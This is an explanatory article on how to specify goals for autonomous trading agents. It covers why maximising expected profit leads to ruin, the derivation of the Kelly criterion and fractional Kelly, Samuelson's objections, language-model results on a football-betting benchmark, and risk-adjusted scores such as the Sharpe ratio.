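# Specifying goals for autonomous trading agents: what to maximise and what to forbid

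## What a trading agent is told to do, and why maximising expected profit leads to ruin

An autonomous trading agent is a computer program that chooses and places trades without a person approving each one. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post for FINRA, which supervises US brokerage firms, describes "trade execution agents" as autonomous systems that analyse markets, generate strategies and carry out transactions under varying degrees of human oversight. A betting agent does the same with a bookmaker's odds instead of market prices. Many of the newer agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so they can read news, write their own forecasting code and take instructions in ordinary English. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes the usual design as a loop in which the agent takes in market information, stores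 experience, reasons its way to a decision, trades, and learns from the outcome.

Trading agents have reached the general public. The American broker Robinhood let customers connect their own agents in May 2026, and more than 150,000 opened accounts for them. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that in late September the company began offering ready-made agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. In its announcement, Robinhood (2026) warns that an agent may place orders without the customer's input on each order and that the customer may lose the entire investment. Whoever sets up such an agent has to decide beforehand what it should pursue and what it may never do.

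### How a goal reaches the agent

An agent can receive a goal as a reward during training, as a written instruction, or as code that sizes bets. All three appear in the football-betting simulation that *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses to test language models. Each model received a bankroll (the money available to stake), years of match data and the bookmakers' odds, and had to bet throughout the 2023–24 English Premier League season.

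The reward route belongs to reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program tries actions, receives a number after each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn high numbers. Whoever writes the formula for that number sets the goal. In the football simulation the reward after matchday *t* is

log(*W*ₜ₊₁ / *W*ₜ),

where *W*ₜ is the bankroll before that day's bets and *W*ₜ₊₁ the bankroll after they settle. Doubling £100 earns the same reward as doubling £1,000, and halving the bankroll cancels a doubling exactly. Had the designers rewarded the plain change in pounds, training would have pushed towards quite different bets. Ruppert lists poorly designed reward functions among the risks of AI agents, because an agent may then optimise for decisions that hurt investors. Grady and colleagues' published results come from existing models, so in those runs the formula served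 as a score.

The models also received a written goal, which was to maximise the long-term growth of the bankroll. Robinhood's customers use written instructions too. They can type "Buy $200 of Ford stock", or set up a standing task that checks the market each morning and trades when certain conditions hold. Such instructions are easy to write and change, but their effect depends on how the model interprets them and whether it acts on them.

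Code is the most exact of the three. A staking function takes a probability and a price and returns an amount to bet, so its formula defines the goal. But the function has an effect only if the agent runs it. In 7 of the 25 runs that Grady and colleagues analysed, the model wrote code for a sensible staking formula and never used it when betting. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote the formula correctly, repeatedly failed to format its commands, and finally bet 98% of its remaining bankroll by accident on a single match between Burnley and Luton. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro used its formula but calculated every stake from a fixed £200 instead of the current bankroll, so its winnings never compounded. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a study of options-trading agents, describes systems in which fixed code specifies the trade and the language model can only veto it.

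Owners often give an agent goals in more than one way, and those goals can conflict. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, followed two fleets of agents whose users wrote a strategy in free text and also set five sliders, such as risk tolerance and trading frequency. In the earlier fleet, of about 3,500 agents, the agents followed the sliders when the two conflicted. In the later fleet, they routinely followed the text over the frequency slider. Users took the sliders for commitments, but the software's designers had determined, intentionally or not, which goal took priority.

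### The running example

The example used throughout is an agent with $10,000 that trades on a prediction market, an exchange for contracts on future events. Each contract costs $0.50 and pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The agent believes that each contract has a 0.55 probability of paying. There are no fees, and the agent can keep making new bets of the same kind, each independent of the earlier ones.

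The *stake* is the amount put at risk on one bet, usually given as a fraction of the bankroll. A stake of $1,000, or 10%, buys 2,000 contracts. If the event happens they pay $2,000, a profit of $1,000; if not, the $1,000 is gone. The *edge* is the expected profit per dollar staked. Here each dollar wins a dollar with probability 0.55 and loses a dollar with probability 0.45:

0.55 × $1 − 0.45 × $1 = $0.10.

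Ten cents on the dollar is the agent's *believed edge*, calculated from its own probability estimate, whereas the *true edge* is calculated from the event's real probability. If the event happens half the time, the true edge is zero, and any fee would make it negative. The gap between the two can be very large. On the opening day of the football season, Burnley lost to the reigning champions, Manchester City, after a forecasting program written by Claude Opus 4.6 had given Burnley a 40.1% chance of winning. The odds returned £8 for every £1 staked on a Burnley win, which implied a 12.5% chance, so the program's believed edge was about 220%.

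*Leverage* means holding a position larger than the money behind it, usually by borrowing. With five-times leverage, the agent could use its $10,000 to buy $50,000 of contracts. A win would bring in $50,000, and a loss would leave it $40,000 in debt. Crypto exchanges that offer leverage normally force a position closed before its losses exceed the money behind it. At five-times leverage, a price move of less than 20% against the position is enough to trigger this. Five-times leverage was the median choice in the later of the fleets that Barton and colleagues studied. Unless stated otherwise, the agent in the running example pays in full and can lose no more than its stake.

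A *drawdown* is the percentage by which the bankroll has fallen from its peak. If the bankroll rises from $10,000 to $16,000 and then falls to $12,000, the drawdown is 25%, even though the agent is still $2,000 ahead. *Ruin* means losing the whole bankroll, or so much of it that the agent can't keep trading. For example, an agent with 40 cents left can't buy a 50-cent contract. Grady and colleagues counted a run as ruined only if it lost everything, which happened in 6 of their 25 runs. They tested the leading models of early 2026, which newer ones have since replaced.

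### Objectives, targets and guard rails

The owner of the $10,000 might write "make as much money as you can", or "make $5,000 by the end of the month", or "never stake more than $500 on one bet". The first instruction gives the agent a quantity to maximise, the second a target to reach, and the third a limit to stay within.

"Make as much money as you can" gives the agent an *objective*, a quantity to make as large as possible. An objective ranks all possible courses of action and sets no amount that counts as enough.

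"Make $5,000 by the end of the month" is a *return target*. An agent that makes $4,900 has failed, just as if it had made nothing. Owners who care about risk may prefer to give the agent a risk-adjusted score. The best known is the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above the risk-free rate by the standard deviation of returns, a measure of how widely they vary. A small, steady profit can score higher than a large, erratic one.

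The $500 limit is a *guard rail*, a rule that forbids an action or halts trading regardless of how much the agent expects to gain. Robinhood's customers can limit how much an agent trades at a time and require it to ask for approval before each transaction. Guard rails don't give an agent a goal, so an agent with a $500 limit and no other instruction could comply by never trading.

### Why the maximiser stakes everything

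The obvious way to make "as much money as you can" precise is expected profit, the average of all possible profits, each weighted by its probability. If the agent stakes a fraction *f* of its $10,000, its expected bankroll after one bet is

$10,000 × (1 + 0.10*f*).

Staking 10% gives an expected $10,100, staking half gives $10,500, and staking everything gives $11,000. Each further dollar staked adds ten cents to the expectation, so the largest possible stake maximises expected profit.

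An agent that plans ahead still stakes everything on every bet. Suppose there will be 20 bets. On the last, the agent maximises expected profit by staking all it has, which makes each dollar it brings to that bet worth $1.10 in expectation. On the nineteenth, it should therefore maximise the expected number of dollars it brings to the twentieth, so it stakes everything again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier bet, and a single loss leaves the agent with nothing.

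| Bets | Expected bankroll | Chance of having any money left | Bankroll if every bet wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,000 | 55% | $20,000 |
| 2 | $12,100 | 30% | $40,000 |
| 5 | $16,105 | 1 in 20 | $320,000 |
| 10 | $25,937 | 1 in 395 | $10.2 million |
| 20 | $67,275 | 1 in 156,000 | $10.5 billion |

After 20 bets the expected bankroll is about $67,000, but no owner ever ends up with that amount. If 156,000 people each gave $10,000 to such an agent, about one of them would finish with $10.5 billion and the rest with nothing. The $67,000 is the average across the whole group, but it is useless as a forecast for any one owner, who has a 70% chance of losing everything within two bets.

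Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Kelly Betting*, point out that an agent maximising expected profit will stake everything on an even-money bet if it has any advantage, however small, and that over many rounds ruin is then almost certain. If the agent in the running example put its chance of winning at 0.501 instead of 0.55, it would still bet everything 20 times over, for an expected gain of about $400 and roughly one chance in a million of keeping any money. Leverage makes this worse. At the original probability of 0.55, betting five times the bankroll raises the expected result of the first bet from $11,000 to $15,000, so a maximiser that can borrow will borrow as much as the lender allows.

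The calculation assumes that the agent can always bet its whole bankroll at the same price. This would soon become impossible in a real market, since the twentieth bet would require more than $5 billion of contracts at 50 cents each. If the market could absorb only a limited amount per bet, then over a long enough run a maximiser would have some reason to protect its bankroll, because it could not make the later bets if it went bust. But this would do little to protect someone with $10,000, whose early bets are small enough for a large market to fill.

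Language models told to make money don't follow this arithmetic strictly either, and most stake far less than their whole bankroll. But some do bet everything. Another Kimi K2.5 run in the football simulation overrode its own staking formula and put its whole bankroll on its final bet. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents $10,000 each, told them to maximise profit, and capped positions at 15% of the account, partly to prevent such bets. Claude Opus 4.6 made a bad forecast for the Burnley match, but it staked only £17 of its £220 on Burnley and £11 on two other bets on the match. It lost all three and still ended the season almost level. Staking to maximise expected profit would have put the full £220 on Burnley and lost it all on the first day of the season.

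### What the instruction leaves out

An agent that stakes everything is following its instruction correctly, because that maximises expected profit. A more capable agent would only find the answer faster. The fault is in the instruction, which counts the ten-billionth dollar as worth exactly as much as the first, when hardly any owner does. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017), a study of how people bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, similarly notes that the expected value of its game keeps rising with the fraction staked, but the outcomes become so skewed that anyone averse to risk will stop well short of 100%.

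One remedy is to change the objective, as the logarithmic reward in the football simulation does. The logarithm of the bankroll falls without limit as the bankroll approaches zero, so no prize, however large, can justify a bet that might lose everything. The stake that maximises the expected logarithm is called the Kelly stake, and in the running example it is 10% of the bankroll.

The other remedy keeps expected profit as the objective but forbids some of the actions that would increase it. With a $500 limit on each bet, the agent would stake $500 every time, because each extra dollar staked still raises its expected profit. Over 20 bets its expected bankroll would be $11,000, and it would be ruined only if it lost all 20, which has about a 1 in 8.6 million chance of happening. An owner can also combine the two remedies, as Hsieh and Barmish do when they maximise logarithmic growth while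 limiting the expected drawdown.

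## Maximising growth: the Kelly rule and what happens when the probabilities are wrong

The Kelly stake is named after John Kelly, a Bell Labs researcher who showed in 1956 that a gambler with favourable odds gets the fastest long-run growth by maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, recalls reading Kelly's paper in 1960, shortly after working out how to beat blackjack by counting cards. He used Kelly's rule to size his blackjack bets and later to run an investment partnership. An agent can apply the rule with a few lines of code, but it has to supply a probability, and a wrong probability produces a wrong stake.

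### Deriving the stake

Suppose a contract costs *q* dollars and pays $1 with probability *p*, and the agent stakes a fraction *f* of its bankroll. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 − *f* + *f*/*q*, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The expected change in the logarithm of the bankroll is therefore

*g*(*f*) = *p* log(1 − *f* + *f*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

This is the *growth rate*. With natural logarithms, a growth rate of 0.005 means that the bankroll typically grows by about 0.5% per bet.

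The logarithm is used because each bet multiplies the bankroll. After 1,000 bets, the bankroll equals the starting amount times 1,000 factors, some above one and some below. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, and over a long run the average term settles close to *g*(*f*). An agent with a higher growth rate therefore ends up richer in almost every sufficiently long run. A higher expected bankroll doesn't guarantee this, because a few extremely lucky runs can account for most of the expected value.

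The growth rate is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when

*p*(1 − *q*) / (*q* + *f*(1 − *q*)) = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *f*).

The left side is the amount that a slightly larger stake adds to the expected logarithm through wins, and the right side is the amount it subtracts through losses. Solving for *f* gives the Kelly stake:

*f*\* = (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*).

In the running example this is (0.55 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 10%, so the agent stakes $1,000 of its $10,000. If it wins, it has $11,000 and stakes $1,100 next; if it loses, it has $9,000 and stakes $900. When the probability is no higher than the price, the formula gives zero or a negative number, and the agent shouldn't buy.

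The Kelly stake depends on the price as well as the edge. A contract that costs $0.10 and pays $1 with probability 0.11 also has an edge of ten cents per dollar staked, but its Kelly stake is only 1.1% of the bankroll, because the agent will lose that bet 89% of the time.

The table compares stakes in the running example over 100 bets. The third column assumes that the agent wins exactly 55 of them, the most likely number.

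| Stake | Growth rate per bet | Bankroll after 55 wins in 100 | Expected bankroll after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0038 | $14,554 | $16,467 |
| 10% | 0.0050 | $16,501 | $27,048 |
| 20% | −0.0001 | $9,863 | $72,446 |
| 40% | −0.0448 | $113 | $505,049 |

Doubling the stake from 10% to 20% eliminates the growth, although every bet still has a positive expected profit. At 20%, a win followed by a loss leaves 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the bankroll, and 55 wins in 100 aren't quite enough to make up for that. The expected bankroll keeps rising because the bankroll becomes enormous in the rare runs with many more wins.

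Thorp shows that this shape is general for small edges. Growth rises up to the Kelly stake, then falls, and reaches zero at about twice that stake. He describes the long run using theorems that the statistician Leo Breiman published in 1961. If the growth rate is positive, the bankroll eventually passes any fixed amount and stays above it. If the rate is negative, the bankroll shrinks towards nothing. If it is exactly zero, the bankroll swings between arbitrarily large values and values arbitrarily close to zero. Breiman also proved that a Kelly bettor's bankroll eventually becomes an arbitrarily large multiple of that of anyone following an essentially different strategy.

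The Kelly stake can take a long time to pull ahead of a smaller one. On a coin that wins 51% of the time, the Kelly stake is 2% of capital. By Thorp's figures, after 10,000 flips, someone staking 2% has only about a 69% chance of leading someone who stakes 1% on the same flips. An agent that trades twice a day would need almost 14 years to make that many bets.

The formula also assumes one bet at a time. If the agent in the running example places two independent bets at once, the best stake on each falls only from 10% to 9.9%. But if both contracts depend on the same event, they amount to a single bet, and the right stake is 10% for the two together. An agent that applied the formula to each contract separately would stake 20% in total, at which growth disappears.

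### When the agent's probability is too high

Suppose the contracts in the running example really pay with probability 0.52. The agent still believes 0.55 and still stakes 10%. Its growth rate is now

0.52 × log 1.1 + 0.48 × log 0.9 = −0.0010.

If an agent overestimates its chance of winning and stakes 10% of its money on each 50-cent contract, it can lose money despite a true edge of four cents on every dollar bet. If it wins 520 of 1,000 bets, its $10,000 shrinks to about $3,600. With the correct probability, it would have staked 4% each time and ended with about $22,000 from the same wins and losses. A 10% stake on a 50-cent contract loses money over time whenever the true probability is below about 0.525.

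So an agent can be right that a contract is cheap and still lose by overestimating how cheap it is. At the full Kelly stake, a win multiplies the bankroll by *p*/*q* and a loss multiplies it by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). Grady and colleagues use this to write the growth rate as the market probability's distance from the truth minus the agent's distance from it, with distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probability distributions. In the example, the price is two percentage points too low and the agent's estimate is three points too high. The market is closer, so the agent loses. Full Kelly staking is profitable in the long run only if the agent's probabilities are more accurate than the prices it trades at.

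The errors that affect the bankroll also tend to be overestimates. The agent buys a contract when its estimate is above the price, so it tends to buy when it overestimates, and to buy more the larger the error, whereas an underestimate tends only to make it miss an opportunity. Thorp gives further reasons to expect overestimates in financial markets. A strategy's past results may come from a chance pattern in the data, and a strategy that works attracts other investors, whose money erodes its edge.

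When Thorp tested a sports-betting system in 1994 with a bankroll of $50,000, he used deliberately low estimates of its edge because betting too much does more harm than betting too little. After 101 days of betting, the profit was $123,000, compared with about $89,000 expected from those estimates. Thorp thinks luck explains at most part of the difference.

### Fractional Kelly

The usual protection is *fractional Kelly*, staking a fixed share *c* of the Kelly stake. In the running example, half Kelly is 5% of the bankroll and quarter Kelly is 2.5%. For small bets, the growth rate is approximately *c*(2 − *c*) times the maximum, so half Kelly gives about 75% of the maximum growth rate and quarter Kelly about 44%.

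The risk falls much faster. Thorp gives an approximation for the chance that the bankroll will ever fall to a share *x* of its starting value:

*x*^(2/*c* − 1).

For a fall to half the starting bankroll, *x* is 0.5. At full Kelly the exponent is 1, so the chance of ever falling that far is 50%. At half Kelly the exponent is 3 and the chance is 12.5%, and at quarter Kelly the exponent is 7 and the chance is 0.8%. An owner who gives an agent $10,000 and lets it bet full Kelly therefore has an even chance of seeing the balance drop to $5,000 or less at some point, even if every probability is correct.

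In this formula, *c* is a multiple of the *true* Kelly stake. If the true probability is 0.52, the true Kelly stake is 4%, and an agent that bets 5%, having calculated that as half Kelly, is actually betting 1.25 times Kelly.

| Stake | Growth if *p* is 0.55 | Chance of ever halving | Growth if *p* is 0.52 | Chance of ever halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (full Kelly at 0.55) | 0.0050 | 50% | −0.0010 | certain |
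| 5% (half) | 0.0038 | 12.5% | 0.0008 | 66% |
| 2.5% (quarter) | 0.0022 | 0.8% | 0.0007 | 22% |

If the agent's probabilities are right, quarter Kelly achieves less than half of the available growth. If they are wrong by three percentage points, it grows almost as fast as half Kelly, with a third of the risk of the capital halving. Thorp reports that most of the gamblers and investors he knows of prefer something near half Kelly. He argues for it partly for comfort and partly because the estimates may be wrong, and the table suggests that an owner with serious doubts about them should bet less. An owner who cares mainly about drawdowns can also maximise growth subject to an explicit limit on them.

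For a single contract priced at 0.50, staking half Kelly on a probability of 0.55 is the same as staking full Kelly on 0.525, the midpoint between the agent's estimate and the price. In general, a share *c* of Kelly is the full Kelly stake for an agent that gives its own estimate a weight of *c* and the market price the rest. An owner who would trust the agent's forecasts and the market's equally should therefore use half Kelly, and one who would trust the market three times as much should use a quarter. Grady and colleagues recount that Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, combined his model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, and then staked only a fraction of Kelly on the result.

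If the contracts pay half the time, the agent has no edge. Every positive stake then has a negative growth rate, and a smaller stake only slows the losses.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics of the Kelly rule but spent decades arguing against it as general advice. *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (Samuelson, 2011, a reprint of a 1979 paper) opens by granting that, over enough bets, someone who maximises the average logarithm of wealth will almost certainly beat someone who follows his own taste for risk. Samuelson still preferred to follow his own taste. A strategy that ends up ahead most of the time can still be the wrong choice for a person who also cares how bad the other outcomes are.

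Economists describe a person's taste for risk with a *utility function*, which assigns a value to each possible amount of wealth. The person chooses the bet with the highest expected utility. In letters to William Ziemba, a finance professor who has long defended the Kelly rule, Samuelson described three investors. Tom values wealth *w* at its square root, Dick at log *w*, and Harriet, who dislikes risk most, at −1/*w*. In the running example, Dick would stake 10% of his bankroll, which is the full Kelly stake, while Tom would stake 19.8% and Harriet 5%.

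These stakes stay the same whether one bet remains or a million. If Harriet stakes 10%, the full Kelly amount, the expected value of 1/*w* after a bet, starting from a bankroll of 1, is 0.55/1.1 + 0.45/0.9 = 1, the same as if she didn't bet. Full Kelly on a favourable contract is therefore worth nothing to her, however often she repeats it. She would be right to reject an agent that bet this way, even though it would very probably make her rich.

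In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) concedes that the objections are correct in theory. The Kelly rule maximises expected utility only for someone with logarithmic utility, and no number of bets guarantees a good result. He illustrates the second point by simulating a bettor who starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an edge of 14% and odds ranging from even money to five to one. Over 1,000 runs, full Kelly produced a median of about $17,000, and 166 runs ended above $100,000. But 130 runs ended at or below $1,000, and the worst ended with $18. With half Kelly, the median was about $8,000, one run ended above $100,000, 46 ended at or below $1,000, and the worst ended with $145.

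The defence of the rule rests on Breiman's results and on experience with long series of bets. Maclean, Thorp and Ziemba (2024), in *Long-term capital growth*, name the highest long-run growth rate as the rule's main advantage and the large bets it can recommend as its main disadvantage. Ziemba also cites Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory, who pointed out that, with probability one, the growth-maximising investor will eventually be ahead of a rival with a lower growth rate and stay ahead forever. He thought this was enough to say that the first investor does better in the long run, but accepted that it doesn't oblige anyone with a finite life to invest that way.

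Markowitz also traced the disagreement to what the owner's utility depends on. If it is a fixed function of final wealth, Samuelson is right that the Kelly rule doesn't become even approximately optimal as the number of bets grows. If it depends on the rate of growth achieved, the Kelly rule is optimal in the limit. Which of these an owner should care about can't be settled mathematically. For example, someone who gives an agent $10,000 to pay next year's rent needs a particular sum, and the growth rate matters little to them.

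The two sides disagree most about Tom. Ziemba argues that nobody should bet more than full Kelly, since a larger stake brings more risk and less growth, and he writes that Tom will eventually go bankrupt. That isn't true in the case Samuelson posed, where an investment is equally likely to quadruple or to fall to a quarter of its value. Tom puts all his money into it and his growth rate is zero, so by Breiman's theorem his wealth swings ever more widely instead of vanishing. Still, few owners would want an agent to behave like Tom, and if an agent that bet this way overestimated its edge even slightly, its growth rate would be negative.

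An owner can use a fraction of Kelly to express a taste for risk and to allow for errors in the agent's probabilities. These reasons are separate, and an owner with Harriet's tastes who trusts the agent and the market equally has both. In the running example, that owner should stake about 2.5%, or a quarter of Kelly.

### People betting on a coin with known odds

The dispute between Samuelson and Ziemba concerns people who bet consistently. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey tested how people bet in practice. They gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Most were students of economics and finance or young professionals at finance firms. The experimenters told them in bold type that the coin would land heads 60% of the time. Players could bet any amount on either side. They would keep their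 final balance up to a cap of $250, which the experimenters disclosed only when a player came close to it.

The Kelly stake for this coin is 20%. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, a player who staked a constant 10% to 20% on heads had about a 95% chance of reaching the maximum. With a constant stake of 5% or 40%, the chance was about 70%. At 5% the player's money grows too slowly for a half-hour game, and at 40%, twice the Kelly stake, growth is close to zero.

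Only 21% of the players reached the maximum, and 28% went bust, which the experimenters defined as finishing with less than $2. Eighteen players bet everything on a single flip. Twenty-nine bet on tails more than five times, although most of those who answered a question about the coin afterwards said they believed it favoured heads. The average bet was 15% of the balance, well within the sensible range, but individual players switched between very small and very large bets, and quite a few thought it best to raise their stakes after a loss.

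The players had little reason to treat $25 as their whole fortune, so some of the wild bets may have been for fun. The hidden maximum also complicates the best strategy. But neither point justifies betting on tails or explains why so many players lost everything despite a large known advantage. Five of the 61 players had heard of the Kelly rule, but one of them barely doubled the $25 and another only broke even after about 100 flips.

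Every player knew the probability, so the poor results came from bad staking. A program that staked 15% of its balance on heads every time would have beaten most of the players without any forecasting ability. Trading agents usually face a harder problem, because nobody gives them the true probability.

### Language models betting on football

*KellyBench*, a football simulation from April 2026 by Grady and colleagues, gives agents the harder problem of making the forecasts as well as sizing the bets. Each season's rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the final bankroll to the initial one, so the score measures total growth, and the Kelly stake maximises its expected value. Each agent could bet on home wins, draws, away wins and whether a match would have more than 2.5 goals. It had to place at least one bet on each matchday, though a penny was enough.

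Five models played the season five times each. The bookmakers' odds included a margin of about 5.3%, so an agent that knew no more than the bookmakers would lose about five pence on each pound it staked, and its correct Kelly stake would be zero.

| Model | Mean return | Best run | Worst run | Ruined runs | Log loss minus market's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
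| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 0.080 |

Every model lost money on average, and only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit. The mean returns understate how badly the weaker models did. Under the logarithmic reward, losing everything scores minus infinity, so a single ruined run makes a model's average score minus infinity.

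Grady and colleagues conclude that poor prediction was the main cause of the losses and that bad staking often made them worse. The last column of the table supports this. *Log loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a lower value means a more accurate forecast. On the bets they selected, all five models had a higher log loss than the odds did, and the models with the largest gaps lost the most. In a market without fees, the growth rate of an agent betting full Kelly equals the market's log loss minus its own, so an agent whose log loss is 0.016 higher than the market's would typically lose about 1.6% of its bankroll per bet. The bookmakers' margin adds to that loss.

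Staking errors turned some of these losses into ruin. In 9 of the 25 runs the agent bet without a principled method for setting its stakes, and in 7, including the Kimi K2.5 run with the accidental 98% bet, it never used the Kelly code it had written. A Gemini 3.1 Pro run staked a total of 38% of its bankroll on 13 bets in the second matchday and never recovered. Another Gemini run lowered its standards until it accepted bets on which it expected to lose 10% on average, and it also went bankrupt.

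Sensible staking couldn't make up for bad forecasts. The GLM-5 run that went bankrupt, on the 76th matchday, used quarter Kelly. The most profitable run, by GPT-5.4, ignored Kelly and staked a flat 8% of its bankroll. It lost ten bets in a row in the spring, then recovered thanks to an £8.64 bet that returned £86.40, including the stake. Luck has a large influence on any one result, because the test covered a single season with five runs per model.

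Claude Opus 4.6's opening bet on Burnley shows how a bad forecast turns into a stake. Treating the odds as a contract priced at £0.125, the Kelly stake for its forecasting program's estimate of 40.1% is

(0.401 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 31.5%

of the bankroll, or about £69 out of £220. The agent's staking code used quarter Kelly, which gives 7.9%, or £17. If the market was right, the correct stake was nothing. The code worked exactly as intended, and its only fault was to take the 40.1% at face value. With full Kelly the agent would have lost almost a third of its money on Burnley alone, so the smaller fraction saved it £52.

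A 220% edge on a newly promoted team playing the champions should have raised suspicion by itself. The forecasting models had little recent top-flight data on promoted teams, and 22 of the 25 runs had no general method for handling them. Some Opus runs noticed that such an edge was implausible but followed their models anyway. The instructions may have encouraged them to do so. To stop the language models from using match results they remembered from training, the researchers told them to follow a rules-based strategy and threatened to ban them for betting on intuition. A rule that shrank every estimate towards the market odds would have complied with those instructions and reduced the stake.

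After the Burnley loss, the same agent found the fault in its forecasting program and replaced the program with one that blended its own estimates with the bookmakers' odds. The agent's bankroll fell as low as £135, then recovered to £219. Across all the runs, the average loss was 11% when the agent kept updating its models and strategies, and 70% when it never did. Stronger language models updated more, so some of that difference may be due to their general ability.

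Better methods could have improved the results. Grady and colleagues asked experts from betting funds what a good strategy should include, and turned the answers into a 52-point checklist covering forecasting and staking. With the checklist, Claude Opus 4.6's average loss over three further runs fell to 0.7%. A human with two years' experience building football models had a week to prepare a strategy, which made 5.1% from just 39 bets. The strategy had a 38% chance of losing money by its own probabilities, so the profit is weak evidence of an edge. The most profitable Opus run is also weak evidence, because the answers had leaked into the backtest behind its strategy.

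In one run, GPT-5.4 worked at length on its forecasting program before its first bet, but later concluded that it couldn't beat the bookmakers' closing odds. Its log loss was 0.974, slightly worse than the market's 0.971. It cut its stakes to a penny on 60% of the matchdays. The Kelly stake is zero for an agent without an edge, and a penny was the smallest stake the rules allowed.

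## Using a risk-adjusted score as the goal

The Kelly rule requires a probability for every bet. Many trading agents never produce one, because they learn directly from past prices which positions to hold. Their designers often train or judge them on a *risk-adjusted score*, a number that rises with the agent's returns and falls with some measure of risk. The investment industry has ranked fund managers by such scores since the 1960s.

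### The main scores

The Sharpe ratio, which William Sharpe proposed in 1966, is

(average return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of returns.

A strategy that beats the risk-free rate by an average of 1% a month, with a standard deviation of 2%, has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Multiplying by the square root of 12 gives the annual figure, about 1.7. The ratio rewards steady returns, and it counts both unusually good and unusually bad months as risk.

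*Mean-variance utility* subtracts risk from return instead of dividing by it:

average return − (λ/2) × variance of returns.

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The owner chooses λ, which sets how heavily the score penalises variance. For small bets, λ = 1 gives nearly the same answer as maximising the growth rate, because log(1 + *r*) is approximately *r* − *r*²/2. In the running example, the best stake is 10.1% of the bankroll with λ = 1 and about 5% with λ = 2, close to full and half Kelly respectively.

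The *Sortino ratio* replaces the standard deviation with the downside deviation, which counts only returns below a chosen target. With a target of zero, the downside deviation is the square root of the average of min(*r*, 0)². The ratio therefore does not penalise an agent for large, irregular gains.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. At the 5% level, over 100 months, it is the average loss in the five worst months. It measures only risk, so a designer has to combine it with a return, usually by subtracting a multiple *c* of CVaR from the return. The combined score can favour extreme stakes. In the running example, a losing bet loses the whole stake *f*, so the score is 0.10*f* − *cf*. The best stake is then the whole bankroll if *c* is below 0.10 and nothing if *c* is above 0.10.

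The ratio of return to the largest drawdown in the whole record is often called the Calmar ratio. It rewards an agent for avoiding long losing runs, unlike the Sharpe ratio, which doesn't depend on the order of returns. But it depends on a single bad stretch, and the largest drawdown can only grow as the record gets longer.

### The case for a single score

Smetters and Zhang (2014), in *A Sharper Ratio*, explain why the Sharpe ratio became popular. If returns follow a normal distribution, the risky portfolio with the highest ratio is the best one for every investor, however rich or cautious. A fund manager can therefore choose investments without knowing anything about the clients. Smetters and Zhang prove that the same holds for some other families of symmetric return distributions whose members differ only in their average and spread.

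A risk-adjusted score can be a better goal than raw return because an investor can scale a portfolio up or down. Suppose one strategy returns 8% above the risk-free rate with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% above it with a standard deviation of 20%. The second earns more, but an investor who borrows to hold 1.5 times as much of the first also gets 12%, with a standard deviation of 15%.

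The ratio helps an agent choose between bets for the same reason. In the running example, each 50-cent contract has a Sharpe ratio of about 0.10 per bet. The 10-cent contract that pays with probability 0.11 has the same edge, but its ratio is only 0.03. For small bets, the highest growth rate an agent can reach is roughly half the square of the Sharpe ratio, or 0.0050 for the first contract and 0.0005 for the second. An agent that ranks the two by expected profit per dollar has no reason to prefer either, whereas one that ranks them by Sharpe ratio chooses the contract that allows ten times the growth.

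A risk-adjusted score can also be the target of an automated search. Darmanin and Vella (2025), in *Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning in Quantitative Trading*, had GPT-4o mini choose each month whether to bet on or against a stock. A second process repeatedly rewrote the model's prompt to raise the Sharpe ratio on past data. Across six technology stocks, the average ratio rose from 0.55 with the first prompt to 1.02 with the last, though for Microsoft it fell from 1.31 to 0.50 at the final step. The tuning used one-year samples from 2012–2020 and the final test covered 2018–2020, so part of the gain may come from fitting the prompt to the test years.

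### Turning the ratio into a reward for each step

Reinforcement learning works best when the agent receives a reward after every action, but the Sharpe ratio is calculated from a whole series of returns. *Reinforcement Learning for Trading* (Moody and Saffell, 1998) addresses this with the *differential Sharpe ratio*, which measures how much the latest return raises or lowers the Sharpe ratio.

The method keeps two running averages, *A* for returns and *B* for squared returns. After each return *R*ₜ it updates them:

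*A*ₜ = *A*ₜ₋₁ + η(*R*ₜ − *A*ₜ₋₁)

*B*ₜ = *B*ₜ₋₁ + η(*R*ₜ² − *B*ₜ₋₁).

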